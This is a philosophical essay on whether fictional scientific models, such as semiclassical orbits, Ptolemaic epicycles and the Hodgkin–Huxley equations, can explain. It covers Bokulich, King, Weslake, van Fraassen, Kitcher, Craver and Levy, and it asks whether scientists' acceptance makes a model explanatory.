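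The last row is the best case for the orbits. The quantum model implies the correct answer for each dent, but the orbit shows at a glance what the harmless dents have in common. In a passage Nguyen quotes, Bokulich says the semiclassical model gives its information without "the tedious quantum calculations for each possible case". This makes the answers easier for a physicist to get, but the semiclassical model doesn't imply more of them than the quantum model does.

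Weslake makes a similar point about an example of Woodward's, in which a gas expands at constant temperature when a piston moves. One explanation of the new pressure follows each of about 10²³ molecules, and another uses the ideal gas law, on which doubling the volume halves the pressure. Woodward claimed that the molecular explanation leaves out the conditions under which the pressure would have been different. Weslake replies that the molecular explanation already contains this information, because the information in the ideal gas law is derived from it by running it for many possible starting positions. At most, it lacks a way of grouping or describing the results, which Weslake thinks isn't explanatory information.

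King is therefore right about what the quantum model implies, at least for how scars depend on the walls. The claim that grouping the answers never adds to an explanation is harder to accept, because someone who knows that dents matter only where the orbit touches the wall seems to understand the scar better than someone with a thousand separate calculations. But this doesn't support a measure based on classes of w-questions, since both people can answer the same questions about the same dents.

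### Depth without fundamental laws

Weslake shows that King's result extends beyond scars. On every version of Hitchcock and Woodward's measure of depth, fundamental laws score at least as high as any others. They are the most accurate, hold under the widest range of changes and depend least on background conditions. If this were the only kind of depth, no explanation in biology or economics could be deeper than the corresponding explanation in fundamental physics. Hitchcock and Woodward don't claim it is the only kind, and Weslake proposes another.

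Weslake's alternative is *abstraction*, the range of possible situations to which a whole explanation applies. An explanation includes both laws and a description of the particular case. The fundamental laws apply to more situations than the ideal gas law, but a description of the exact positions and velocities of 10²³ molecules fits only one state of the gas. An explanation that cites only volume and temperature applies to that state and countless others. It even applies to possible worlds with different fundamental laws, since the ideal gas law can hold whether molecules obey Newtonian or quantum mechanics.

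An explanation is more abstract than a fundamental one when it meets two conditions:

- it applies in every possible situation in which the fundamental explanation applies;
- it also applies in some possible situations in which the fundamental explanation doesn't.

Like King's comparison, this needs no counting. It ranks two explanations only when one covers every situation the other covers.

The orbits meet these conditions fairly well. A complete quantum explanation of the scars in one stadium specifies all of its walls. The orbit explanation applies to that stadium and to others where a ball's closed path would have the same length and stability, even if the walls differ elsewhere. It also applies to microwaves in a metal cavity, which involve no electrons. This advantage holds only for the general tendency of scars to form along an orbit, not for a strong scar in one particular state.

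Abstraction might therefore support something close to Bokulich's claim that the orbits explain more deeply. King notes that Weslake's account may be more promising for less fundamental explanations but doesn't pursue it, and admits not having shown that every notion of structure must fail. King predicts that any attempt to *quantify* structure will run into the same difficulties, but abstraction orders explanations without quantifying them.

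Weslake's account won't exclude epicycles, however. Two circular motions of the right sizes and speeds make a planet appear to go backward whatever keeps it moving, so an explanation that cites only the circles seems more abstract than Newton's. One could object that the epicycle explanation doesn't apply to our solar system, because Mars has no epicycle. But taken that literally, the orbit explanation doesn't apply to electrons either. If translating the orbits into real waves is enough to make that explanation apply, translating the epicycles into the Earth's real motion should be enough too. Weslake's account isn't at fault here, because it ranks explanations by depth and leaves it to another theory, such as Woodward's, to determine what counts as an explanation.

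### A solar system built as Ptolemy thought

In *Distinguishing Explanatory from Nonexplanatory Fictions*, Bokulich concedes that the number of answers a model provides can't distinguish the orbits from the epicycles, and she doesn't rely on it. She also argues that if the solar system had been built as Ptolemy thought, with planets moving on epicycles around a stationary Earth, his model would have explained retrograde motion.

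This is a good argument against any test that examines only the model. Ptolemy's model has the same circles and equations in both solar systems and gives the same answers to the same questions, so such a test must give the same result for both. But the model explains retrograde motion in only one of them, so one of the results must be wrong.

People can build such systems on a computer. *Modeling the History of Astronomy* (Timberlake, 2013) describes activities in which students work with the models of Ptolemy, Copernicus and Tycho Brahe, then observe a fictitious solar system and construct models from what they see. A programmer could make a planet in a fictitious system appear to go backward by giving it an epicycle or by moving the observer, and the students would see the same sky either way. A diagram of epicycles would explain the planet's motion in the first case but not in the second.

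The argument has less force against structural fit, because structural fit is a relation between a model and its target, and the targets here are different. Holding the Earth still would change nothing in Ptolemy's system, where it is already still, but in ours Mars would no longer appear to go backward, since an observer at a fixed point inside its orbit would always see it move in the same direction. Ptolemy's model, taken literally, therefore gives the wrong answer for our solar system. Bokulich requires an explanatory model to capture the pattern of dependence *correctly*, so epicycles arguably fail her structural condition, and King's claim that all models meet it is too broad.

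Taken literally, the orbits give wrong answers too. They imply that an obstacle away from an electron's path wouldn't affect it, just as it wouldn't affect a ball, but the obstacle would disturb the electron's wave at least slightly. Physicists avoid this mistake by using semiclassical theory to decide which conclusions to draw from the orbits. A defender of Ptolemy could ask to treat the epicycles the same way and trust them only for the positions of planets in the sky.

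But with that restriction, the epicycle model can no longer be used to work out what would change the planets' positions. It is only an elaborate table of those positions, whereas the classical orbits, with their own restrictions, can still be used to work out how moving a wall would change the scars. This difference comes from what retrograde motion and scars actually depend on, so it would remain even if every astronomer believed in epicycles again.

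Someone could instead keep the w-questions and use the translation key, so that the epicycle of Mars stands for the Earth's orbit. The model then correctly predicts what would happen if the Earth were held still. The second term in the equation for **M** − **E** would stop turning, and the backward motion would disappear. Read this way, the model explains retrograde motion, but the explanation is Copernicus's in Ptolemy's notation, and by Nguyen's reasoning the model is no longer a fiction.

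A structural test can exclude literal epicycles, but only if someone thinks to ask whether the path of Mars depends on the Earth's motion. Ptolemy had argued that the Earth doesn't move, so an astronomer who believed him would have had little reason to ask.

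## Does a model explain only because scientists accept it?

Astronomers' existing beliefs can keep them from noticing that a model explains nothing. Bokulich's third condition, the justificatory step, gives scientists' beliefs a larger role, because it makes the current state of science part of the test a model must pass. King objects that a model would then explain whatever today's scientists think it explains. Whether the objection succeeds depends on how much the step leaves to scientists.

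### What the justificatory step asks for

In *Distinguishing Explanatory from Nonexplanatory Fictions*, Bokulich divides the step into three parts:

- a relevance relation, set by current scientific knowledge, which fixes what kinds of factor may count in an answer;
- a domain of application, meaning the phenomena that the model covers and how far people can trust it there;
- a translation key, which turns statements about the fiction into true conclusions about the target.

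For quantum scars, current physics treats classical orbits as relevant to the shape of an electron's wave. The domain includes the average tendency of states in a band of energies, but not which single state has the strongest scar. Periodic orbit theory serves as the key, allowing a physicist to infer, for example, that an orbit with period *T* favours energies about *h*/*T* apart.

Bokulich holds that the scientific community negotiates which representations are adequate. In later work, Bokulich calls a fiction "credentialed" if it is one "the scientific community has examined in relation to a veridical [accurate] representation" and found adequate for certain purposes. Scientists can do this in several ways. Physicists have shown that Newton's gravitational force closely approximates general relativity when bodies move slowly and gravity is weak, as in the oceans. For other fictions, scientists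 might show that the model and its target belong to the same universality class, as Batterman and Rice do for the lattice gas.

Her third example is James Clerk Maxwell's model of the ether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried electromagnetic effects. Maxwell imagined it as a system of spinning vortices with small wheels between them, and knew it was imaginary. He reasoned from this system that electromagnetic waves travel at the speed of light, and concluded that light is an electromagnetic wave. The vortices seem to have been credentialed because equations of the same form describe them and the real phenomenon. That is weak support on its own, since a pendulum and an electric circuit also share their equations. Maxwell's conclusion about light was correct, but the shared equations gave him limited grounds for trusting the model on other matters.

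Bokulich describes her approach as broadly realist and insists that an explanation must give genuine insight into how the world is, so scientists' acceptance is not enough to make a model explanatory. The conclusions scientists draw using the key must be true. A fictional model must let them draw correct inferences about the target, including inferences about what would happen in other circumstances. She also says that credentialing is fallible, though no more so than the rest of science. If acceptance made a model explanatory, the community could never be wrong to accept one.

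### King's charge

King argues in *On Structural Accounts of Model-Explanations* that if every model meets the structural condition, only the justificatory step is left to separate models that explain from models that don't. King thinks this step merely describes current judgements about which models explain, and gives no reason why anyone *ought* to count a model as explanatory. Philosophers have traditionally wanted an account of explanation to supply such reasons, so that it could show that a popular explanation is a bad one.

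King objects only to how much depends on the justificatory step, not to having one. The objection is strongest against the relevance relation. King points out that contemporary science excludes epicycles, barometers that cause storms, and shadows that cause the heights of flagpoles, but this is a poor account of what is wrong with the barometer. Meteorologists exclude it as a cause of storms because turning its needle doesn't change the wind. An account of explanation should state that reason, not just report their verdict.

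The charge is less convincing against the other two parts. Suppose a physicist used the bow-tie orbit to work out which single state in a narrow band has the strongest scar. A critic could calculate the states and show that this was a mistake, even if everyone else in the field approved of the method. A critic could likewise show that a translation key leads to false conclusions. Both criticisms would rest on something other than opinion. King's starting point is also too strong, since Ptolemy's epicycles, taken literally, arguably fail the structural condition.

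But Bokulich can't answer King with the key alone. She wants the key to do more than convert one set of predictions into another. To tell whether it does, we have to know what the phenomenon depends on, which is the subject of the structural condition. King is right that the account would have a serious problem without a working structural condition.

### Evidence that a model fits

Bokulich argues that a model's form can't settle whether it explains, because the same model could explain in one world and not in another. She then turns to current knowledge to settle it. Her claim about form is right, but her appeal to current knowledge is ambiguous.

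Parents use a thermometer to find out whether a child has a fever, but the thermometer doesn't cause the fever. If it is broken, they may reasonably believe that a sick child is well. Similarly, current knowledge may be the best evidence about whether a model captures what an outcome depends on, but what the outcome depends on is the same whatever anyone knows. The argument about different worlds supports only this weaker claim, because the two worlds differ in how the target works, not in what their inhabitants believe about it.

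The translation key illustrates the distinction. Suppose *h*/*T* is 10 units for some orbit in a stadium, so the energies that favour scars are about 10 units apart. Now suppose someone had made a mistake in the derivation, so that the accepted key gave 2*h*/*T*, and every physicist trusted it.

| | Physicists accept the key | Physicists don't accept the key |
|---|---|---|
| The key gives 10 units | They are right, and have reason to use the model | The model would give them correct answers, but they have no reason to trust it yet |
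| The key gives 20 units | They trust the model and get wrong answers | They are right not to trust it |

The favoured energies are 10 units apart in every cell of the table. Acceptance determines what physicists do with the model and may determine whether it is reasonable for them to use it, but it does not affect whether the model's answers are correct.

Bokulich says that credentialing takes time and that some fictions are further along than others, which supports the same reading. It is more natural to say that physicists gradually found out that the orbits explain the scars than that the orbits gradually began to explain them. If credentialing made a model explanatory, the second description would be right, and the orbits would have begun to explain the scars as more physicists checked the theory, although nothing about the scars or the walls had changed.

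Someone could accept all this and still give scientists a larger role. Correct answers to the wrong question may not amount to an explanation, and perhaps the scientific community decides what the question is.

### Van Fraassen's why-questions

The best-known version of this idea comes from Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*. On this theory an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and a why-question has three parts:

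*Q* = ⟨*P*, *X*, *R*⟩.

*P* is the topic, the fact that someone asks about. *X* is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes *P*. *R* is the relevance relation, which determines what sort of reason the person is asking for. Salmon, in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, illustrates the theory with a Bunsen flame that turned yellow. The other alternatives are that it stayed blue, turned green or turned orange, and the relevance relation is that of cause to effect. The answer is that someone put rock salt in the flame. Rock salt contains sodium, and sodium compounds turn such flames yellow.

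A statement *A* is the core of a direct answer, "because *A*", if *P* is true, every other member of *X* is false, *A* is true, and *A* bears the relation *R* to *P* and *X*. The context supplies *X*, *R* and the background knowledge, *K*, which determines whether the question arises. It arises if *K* implies that *P* is the only true member of *X* and doesn't rule out every possible answer. For example, the question of why the flame turned yellow doesn't arise if, as far as anyone knows, it stayed blue.

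An answer can be good in one conversation and useless in another because the questions have different contrast classes. Only people with untreated syphilis get the disease paresis, and most of them never do. If a mother asks why her eldest son has paresis and his brothers don't, his untreated syphilis is a good answer. But it doesn't explain why he has paresis and the other members of his country club don't, if they all have untreated syphilis too.

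The relevance relation varies too. Van Fraassen borrows an example from Norwood Russell Hanson, in which a doctor attributes a death on the road to bleeding, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a faulty brake and a town planner to tall shrubs at the corner. These answers are hard to combine because the planner takes the bad brake as given and considers what would have happened without the shrubs, while the carriage-builder takes the shrubs as given and considers better brakes. The answer someone gives therefore depends on their interests, but whether better brakes would have prevented the death is a fact about the car and the road.

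Van Fraassen applies this to the flagpole problem with a story. A visitor to a French country house asks why a tower has to cast such a long shadow over the terrace. The owner says he built it 175 feet high because Marie Antoinette would have been 175 years old that year. A maid says the owner had killed a servant he loved, and vowed that the tower's shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love. If she is right, the length of the shadow explains the height of the tower, so a change of context has reversed the usual direction of explanation.

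Salmon replies that the owner's earlier desire for a long shadow explains the height, and that this desire is a cause like any other. Kitcher adds, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, that the shadow's length is informative in the story because it reveals what the builder intended, but that the story doesn't show what is wrong with the ordinary deduction of a pole's height from its shadow. This seems right, and it applies to every flagpole whose builder never thought about shadows.

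### Kennedy's horoscope

The larger difficulty is that nothing in the formal theory restricts *R*, so any made-up list will do. Let *P* be the fact that the flame turned yellow, and let *A* be the fact that Mars has two moons. We can define *R* as a list with one entry:

*R* = {⟨*A*, ⟨*P*, *X*⟩⟩}.

*A* now bears *R* to the topic and its alternatives because the list that defines *R* includes that pairing. "Because Mars has two moons" is therefore a direct answer to "Why did the flame turn yellow?" Newman used the same method to arrange a spoon, a candle, the Eiffel Tower and Mars in a ring.

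Kitcher and Salmon published this objection in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987). Their main example is less artificial. The topic is that John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963, the alternatives are that he died on another day in 1963 or survived the year, and the relevance relation is astral influence. The answer describes the positions of the sun, moon, planets and stars at his birth, and an astrologer has a theory from which his death on that day follows.

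Van Fraassen also has criteria for ranking answers, but as Salmon shows, the horoscope does very well on them:

- How probable is the answer? Astronomical records make the positions practically certain.
- How strongly does it favour the topic over the alternatives? According to the astrologer's theory, Kennedy was bound to die on that day.
- Is any other answer better, or does another make this one irrelevant? By astrological standards, nothing matters more than the sky at a person's birth.

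The second and third of these results assume that the astrologer's probabilities are the ones to use. Salmon argues that a theory which measures relevance by people's own degrees of belief gives no grounds for rejecting those probabilities, since a sincere believer in astrology finds the horoscope relevant. To exclude the horoscope, we need to know that the positions of the planets have no real bearing on when people die.

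Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that van Fraassen does restrict relevance. He writes that context selects only among factors that are already scientifically relevant, and astrology isn't accepted science. A scientist should therefore reject the question about astral influence rather than rank answers to it. They add that Kitcher and Salmon, who appeal to what counts as relevant "in the context of twentieth-century science", reject the question on the same grounds. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, also thinks the objection misunderstands the role of context in the theory.

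This is fair to van Fraassen's intentions, and Salmon agrees that he never meant to allow just anything. But it fits the formal theory less well. Van Fraassen discusses the question of why an electrical conductor has warped, and says that if the question asks for the events that led up to the warping, even witches' spells would count as relevant, because answers are evaluated later. He restricts the relevant factors to scientific ones in his informal remarks, but not in his definition of an answer.

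Adding the restriction to the definition would rule out the horoscope, but the definition would then depend on what "scientifically relevant" means. In the passage that Lloyd and Anderson rely on, van Fraassen describes factors "which are (or which the scientific theory lists as) objectively relevant". This phrase covers both factors that are in fact relevant and factors that a theory lists as relevant. These are usually the same, but the dispute over acceptance is about cases in which they differ.

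Lloyd and Anderson think the difference has no effect on scientific practice, because scientists can find out what is objectively relevant only through the theories they accept. One of their own examples shows what this view leaves out. Someone asks why one person in a group developed lung cancer, and wants an answer in terms of smoking. Jane, whose scientific community has a theory that links smoking to cancer, answers that the person smoked two packs a day for twenty years. Dick rejects the question. He is entitled to do so if he justifiably holds a scientific theory on which smoking is irrelevant, but not if his only reason is that a tarot reader told him it is.

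In the second case Dick may be reasonable, but the smoking still caused the cancer. Lloyd and Anderson have given a good account of when a person is justified in offering or refusing an explanation. They concede that a realist will also want to know what makes an explanation correct, and say that an empiricist will refuse to answer. This refusal fits van Fraassen's wider philosophy. He holds that accepting a theory means believing only that it is right about everything observable, and in *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, a chapter of *The Scientific Image*, he treats explanatory power as a reason to use a theory, not to think it true. Kitcher and Salmon argue that he can't both exclude the horoscope and keep this view, because any restriction strong enough to exclude it would give theories an objective merit beyond fitting what people observe.

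Van Fraassen also considers an omniscient being with no particular interests. It would have all the information needed to answer any why-question, but no why-question would arise for it, so it would have no explanations. He compares this to the way a person is a neighbour only in relation to somebody else. The comparison is good, but it doesn't help the view that acceptance makes a model explanatory, because who someone's neighbours are depends on where that person lives, not on whom they accept as a neighbour.

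### Kitcher's explanatory store

Kitcher concludes that the central task for a theory of explanation is to say which relevance relations are genuine. He leaves open whether the same relations hold for every science and period. He suggests that the ideal relations might stay the same while changes in belief alter which questions people can properly ask.

His own proposal starts with everything that a scientific community believes. The community's explanatory store is the set of derivations that best unifies those beliefs, roughly the set that derives as many of them as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible. The patterns must also be strict enough that people can't use them to derive whatever they like. A derivation explains, relative to those beliefs, if it belongs to the store.

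This gives an answer to the flagpole problem without mentioning causes. If sixty of a hundred objects are in sunlight and forty are in the dark, a pattern that derives an object's height from how it was made or how it grew covers all hundred. A pattern that derives height from the length of a shadow covers only the sixty. Anyone who used the shadow pattern would still need the first one for the other forty, so the shadow pattern stays out of the store because it adds no conclusions.

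The store depends on a community's beliefs about things other than explanation, so a community could be convinced that shadows explain heights and be wrong by the standard of its own other beliefs. Kitcher's view is therefore stricter than the view that acceptance is enough. It still implies that two communities with different beliefs can have different stores. Kitcher responds that the *correct* explanations are those that would remain in the store in the long run, as science developed rationally. On his account, today's scientists can be mistaken about what explains, but science at the end of that process could not be.

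Unification alone probably cannot always determine the right direction of explanation. If every object in the example stood in sunlight, the two patterns would cover the same objects, and Kitcher would need another reason to prefer the first. An intervention on the shadow would still distinguish the two patterns.

### Explanations that scientists can use

Henk de Regt gives scientists a different role. In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), he argues that scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an adequate explanation of it based on a theory that is intelligible to them. A theory is intelligible if its qualities help them use it, which depends on their skills as well as the theory. One test is whether they can see roughly what follows from the theory without an exact calculation.

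The kinetic theory of gases passes this test for most people with some training in physics. They can see without solving an equation that if a gas in a closed container gets hotter, its molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure rises. A student who had memorized the equations but could not picture moving molecules might calculate the same pressure and understand it less well.

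De Regt's view can explain why physicists find the orbits more illuminating than a full quantum calculation of scars. They have years of practice with balls and paths, and can quickly see which dents in the wall won't matter. Physicists who had learned to think in terms of waves and never studied classical mechanics might find the orbits no help.

De Regt requires explanations to be consistent and fit the evidence, as well as being intelligible. Without those further requirements, a horoscope would be a good explanation for astrologers, who can read a great deal from a chart without calculation. It also takes skill to see at a glance that a dent is harmless, but the dent would be harmless even if nobody had that skill. His account is best read as describing how well a model serves particular people, which can vary while the facts about what depends on what stay the same.

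### Explanations as things in the world

The ontic conception, which takes explanations to be parts of the world, is at the opposite extreme from acceptance. José Alberto Coffa introduced the idea, and Salmon developed it in opposition to Hempel's view that an explanation shows why an event was to be expected. Suppose a radioactive atom had one chance in a thousand of decaying in a certain minute, and it did decay. Hempel's view leaves the decay unexplained, because nobody could have expected it. On Salmon's view, we explain it by fitting it into the statistical pattern it belongs to, however unlikely it was.

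Salmon wavered over whether an explanation is whatever produced the event or a statement that reports it. Craver and Strevens give priority to what produced the event. On their view, the noise that damaged a musician's hearing explains the damage even if nobody ever finds out, and what scientists accept is irrelevant. Fictions such as electron paths and gravitational forces are a problem for this view, because they don't exist and so can't be among the things in the world that explain.

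Bokulich thinks this resistance to fictions rests on a mistake about what explanations are. Almost everything is responsible for something, so on the ontic conception almost every rock and molecule would be a scientific explanation. She also uses Cory Wright's argument that "caused" and "explains" can't mean the same thing. "The noise caused the hearing loss" describes something that happened at a particular time, while "the noise explains the hearing loss" doesn't. And Craver wants a theory of explanation to distinguish good explanations from bad ones, although by his own account the causes in the world are neither good nor bad.

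These objections count against the claim that explanations are identical with causes, but they imply little about acceptance. There would be no diagnoses without doctors, but whether a diagnosis is correct still depends on the patient. Craver can therefore concede that explanations are representations and still insist that they explain only if they accurately describe the mechanisms at work. Bokulich thinks defenders of the ontic conception now hold this position, and the real disagreement is over how accurate the description has to be.

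Bokulich cites Benjamin Sheredos against the demand that an explanation accurately describe a mechanism. Sheredos points out that scientists value general explanations. An explanation of why loud noise damages hearing isn't about any one ear, so it is unclear which concrete thing it would have to match. A defender of the demand could answer that such an explanation is accurate if it is accurate about each ear it covers. Maxwell's vortices and the tides are better evidence for Bokulich, because those models are inaccurate about the cases they are supposed to explain.

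In *Toward an Eikonic Conception of Explanation*, Bokulich names her alternative after the Greek word for an image. On this view, scientists directly explain a particular representation of the phenomenon rather than the phenomenon itself, and that representation belongs to a research programme with its own aims. The community therefore helps choose the explanandum as well as the model. But Bokulich also holds that a representation explains only if it gives people a grasp of true information about what depends on what. Without some such requirement, she says, an explanation might give us no information about the world.

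Different projects require different degrees of accuracy in the rest of the representation. An oceanographer can use a Newtonian force to explain why the tides vary over the month, but a physicist can't use one to explain what gravity *is*, because the physicist's aim is to find out what exists. The aims of a scientific community therefore help to determine whether a fiction is good enough for a given question, but not whether the answer is correct. If all oceanographers believed that the tides would grow if the Moon moved farther away, they would be wrong, and a model with that implication would not explain the tides.

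## Can an account of explanation overrule scientists' judgement?

Oceanographers who believed that the tides would grow if the Moon moved farther away could discover their mistake within a month, because the Moon's distance varies over each orbit. Disagreements are harder to settle when both sides accept a theory's predictions and disagree only about whether it explains anything. Newton and Leibniz disagreed in this way about gravity, and philosophers still disagree about Hodgkin and Huxley's model of the nerve impulse. Anyone who uses an account of explanation to take a side needs grounds for concluding that some very good scientists misjudged an explanation.

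### Newton and Leibniz on gravity

According to Newton's law of gravitation, a body of mass *M* gives any other body at a distance *r* an acceleration towards it of

*a* = *GM*/*r*².

Leibniz denied that Newton's theory of gravity explained the planets' motions. He thought that bodies influence one another only through a mechanical process that connects them, and Newton had described no such process between the Sun and the planets. Leibniz regarded the theory as an instrument for calculation. Newton disagreed, writing in the *Principia* that he had "explained the phaenomena of the heavens and of our sea". In the same passage, he wrote that he had not found the cause of gravity and would not guess at one. According to Woodward, most physicists a generation or two later accepted that the theory describes a causal relationship.

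The dispute between Newton and Leibniz is hard to reconcile with the view that acceptance makes a theory explanatory. On that view, they had almost nothing to argue about, because neither was making a claim about what most scientists thought.

Jansson (2014), in *Causal Theories of Explanation and the Challenge of Explanatory Disagreement*, argues that the dispute is awkward for causal accounts as well. These accounts rely on the direction of causation to determine the direction of explanation. Newton's law of gravitation can be rearranged to *M* = *ar*²/*G*, which lets us calculate the Earth's mass from the Moon's motion. The Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away and accelerates towards the Earth at about 0.0027 metres per second squared, so the Earth's mass must be about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms. But the Moon's motion doesn't explain the Earth's mass. On a causal account, this is because the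 mass affects the motion, and not the reverse. It follows that someone who doesn't know whether a law describes causes can't know whether it explains. Newton claimed to have explained the tides and professed not to know the cause. Jansson thinks this position was perfectly sensible, but on a causal account it seems to make no sense.

Woodward thinks people who worried about action at a distance misunderstood causation. Many causes work through a continuous process, but nothing in the idea of a cause requires it. Jansson agrees, but replies that people could doubt action at a distance without making that mistake. A scientist can reject a proposed cause because it conflicts with a well-supported theory of how causes actually work. Physicists today doubt that any influence travels faster than light because of the theory of relativity, not because of the meaning of "cause". The historian Mary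 Hesse noted that the phenomena Francis Bacon was readiest to ascribe to action at a distance suggested witchcraft, astrology and telepathy, so it isn't surprising that action at a distance lost credibility along with them. Woodward's diagnosis also fits Newton badly. If Newton had thought that causes must act locally and that only causes explain, he should have agreed with Leibniz that his own theory didn't explain.

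A defender of Woodward could say that Newton doubted only how gravity works. He would surely have agreed that the planets would move differently if the Sun were heavier, which seems enough for causation in Woodward's broad sense. Jansson replies that it isn't enough, because a change in the Sun's mass counts as an intervention only if it affects the planets through the mass and by no other route. Nobody can judge that without knowing something about the routes. Woodward holds that Newton's theory provides this knowledge, since its rules for combining forces show how to subtract any side effects. According to Jansson, it does so only for someone who has already interpreted the theory causally.

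This is a fair point about the order in which people learn things, but it may overstate Newton's doubt. Suppose some hidden factor fixed both the Sun's mass and the planets' accelerations, as air pressure fixes both a barometer's reading and the wind. If Newton had taken that possibility seriously, he would have had good reason to doubt that the Sun's mass explained the orbits. If he dismissed it, he already believed that the orbits depend on the Sun's mass, whatever connects the two. His words fit the second reading, because he said he lacked the cause of *gravity*. Jansson rightly objects that a cause can act in proportion to mass without mass being the cause, but if Newton had left this open, he would have had a weaker claim to have explained anything.

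Jansson's other argument doesn't depend on what Newton believed. A causal theorist could most easily concede that laws can also explain on their own, without causes. But then the flagpole problem returns, because the calculation of the Earth's mass from the Moon's motion counts as an explanation from laws, and the causal theorist can say only that it isn't a *causal* explanation. The causal theorist also can't easily confine law-based explanation to a separate area, such as mathematics, because people expect causal explanations of falling bodies and orbits. Strevens suggests treating the unknown mechanism of gravity as a black box and asking why the planets move as they do *given* that their acceleration depends on mass and distance. Jansson points out that "depends on" already has a direction, which is what needed support.

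A causal theorist can therefore make sense of Newton by attributing to him a belief about what the orbits depend on, but not by accepting that laws alone can be explanatory.

### The Hodgkin–Huxley equations

A nerve cell sends a signal by briefly reversing the voltage across its membrane. At rest the inside of the cell is 60 to 70 millivolts negative. During a nerve impulse, or action potential, the membrane lets sodium ions in and the voltage rises to about +35 millivolts. Then it lets potassium ions out and the voltage falls again. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley studied this in the giant nerve fibre of the squid and published a set of equations for the currents involved. The potassium current is

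*g* × *n*⁴ × (*V* − *E*),

where *V* is the voltage, *E* is the voltage at which potassium would stop flowing, and *g* is the membrane's maximum conductance for potassium, meaning how easily the ions can pass when the way is fully open. The variable *n* changes with voltage and time and lies between 0 and 1. When *n* is 0.5, *n*⁴ is about 0.06, so the conductance is 6 per cent of its maximum, and when *n* is 0.9 it is about 66 per cent. The sodium current has the same form, with *m*³*h* in place of *n*⁴.

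Hodgkin and Huxley didn't know what *n*, *m* and *h* represented in the membrane. In *A quantitative description of membrane current* (1952), they warned that their experiments were unlikely to reveal the molecular events behind the changes in permeability. They chose the powers 4 and 3 because the resulting curves fitted the data and were easy to work with.

In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver concludes that Hodgkin and Huxley's equations summarize the action potential but don't explain it, just as Ptolemy's circles summarize the planets' paths. In his view, the model became an explanation only after the discovery of ion channels, the pores through which the ions pass. He cites Hodgkin and Huxley, who wrote that their success was not evidence that the equations were "anything more than an empirical description" of the permeability changes.

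But Levy, in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, quotes the next sentence of the passage, in which Hodgkin and Huxley say that fairly simple permeability changes are "a sufficient explanation of the wide range of phenomena" that the equations fit. The two sentences are consistent, because Hodgkin and Huxley thought they had explained the impulse by changes in permeability but had not explained why the permeability changes. Craver, in *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model*, says that either deriving a phenomenon from physical laws isn't enough to explain it, or Hodgkin and Huxley were wrong to say that their model was no explanation. The full passage allows a third possibility, that they never said this about the impulse as a whole.

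Craver doesn't rest the case on their testimony. He points out that history can't settle whether such models *ought* to count as explanatory, since Hodgkin and Huxley might have failed to notice that theirs was. He argues instead that explanatory models are more useful for control, because someone who knows the mechanism can tell when a regularity will break down. He illustrates this with Daniel Povinelli's experiments on chimpanzees, which used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a trap in its floor. Three of seven learned to insert the stick at the end farther from the peanut. When Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and harmless, they kept doing this because they had learned a rule that worked without learning why.

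The equations do much better than the chimpanzees' rule. Hodgkin and Huxley fitted them only to records from the voltage clamp, a device that holds the membrane at a chosen voltage and measures the current needed to keep it there. They then used the equations, without further adjustment, to calculate the shape and speed of a travelling impulse and the recovery period after it. The clamp also helps answer another of Craver's objections, that equations alone don't distinguish causes from effects. In a working nerve, voltage affects conductance, conductance affects current, and current affects voltage. The clamp breaks this loop by fixing the voltage whatever the ions do, which is close to an intervention in Woodward's sense. Pence (2017), in *Potential Controversies*, likewise argues that the model is causal and that Craver misreads it.

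Levy defends the model by separating the question of what makes the membrane's conductance change from the question of how small molecular events add up to a spike in the whole cell. The equations do little to answer the first question, but Levy thinks they answer the second with a very simple picture. The membrane contains many gates, each either open or shut, and the probability that a gate is open depends on the voltage and not on the other gates. If ten gates each have a 30 per cent chance of being open, the number open at any moment could easily be one or five. With 10,000 gates, it will nearly always be between 2,900 and 3,100. The whole cell therefore behaves smoothly and predictably, although each gate opens at random.

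Hodgkin and Huxley had some evidence for this picture. They found no electrical sign that molecules were carrying the ions across, and warming the fibre changed how fast the conductance rose but not its maximum. Better evidence came around 1980, when researchers recorded from single sodium channels. The currents switched on and off in random steps, and a few hundred of them added together resembled the current of a whole cell. Researchers could see this without knowing the structure of a channel. Levy therefore distinguishes a *sketch*, which has gaps that scientists would like to fill, from an *abstraction*, which omits details that don't matter to the question. Levy counts the model as an abstraction, while Craver counts it as a sketch, even when combined with what Hodgkin and Huxley knew about ions and membranes.

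Both descriptions seem right, depending on what is being explained. The term *n*⁴ doesn't explain why the conductance rises with voltage, and Craver is right to call that part of the model phenomenological. But the equations do give a good explanation of why the voltage shoots up and falls back, and they correctly imply that blocking the sodium current will prevent a normal spike.

Craver's own comparison with Newton makes it harder to demand a mechanism. He contrasts the Hodgkin–Huxley model with Newton's theory of gravity, which he says Newton presented to show how and why the planets move as they do. But Newton had no mechanism for gravity, and Leibniz objected to his theory for much the same reason that Craver objects to the Hodgkin–Huxley equations. If Newton's theory explained orbits without a mechanism for attraction, the lack of a mechanism for permeability can't by itself show that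 the equations fail to explain the nerve impulse. Craver allows that some explanations may not be mechanistic, so he isn't contradicting himself, but he needs a further reason to treat the two cases differently.

Counting scientists' opinions wouldn't decide the matter. Kenneth Cole, who worked with Hodgkin and Huxley, said their model summarized thousands of experiments in a "neat tidy little package". *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist*, a history of the field, credits the 1952 papers with explaining the origins of the action potential, and adds that they made no commitment about the underlying structures. *Two scientific perspectives on nerve signal propagation* describes separate communities that study the nerve signal with incompatible approaches, so the answer could also depend on which community one asked.

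### Where the standard comes from

A philosopher who overrules scientists might be applying a standard independent of what scientists call an explanation. Craver's appeal to control comes close to this. An advantage of such a standard is that a philosopher could use it to condemn a whole field, but it is hard to say why the field should care. "Because it will help you control things" persuades only people who want control. Most scientists do want it, or at least want to know what would make a difference, so the standard isn't entirely external to their practice.

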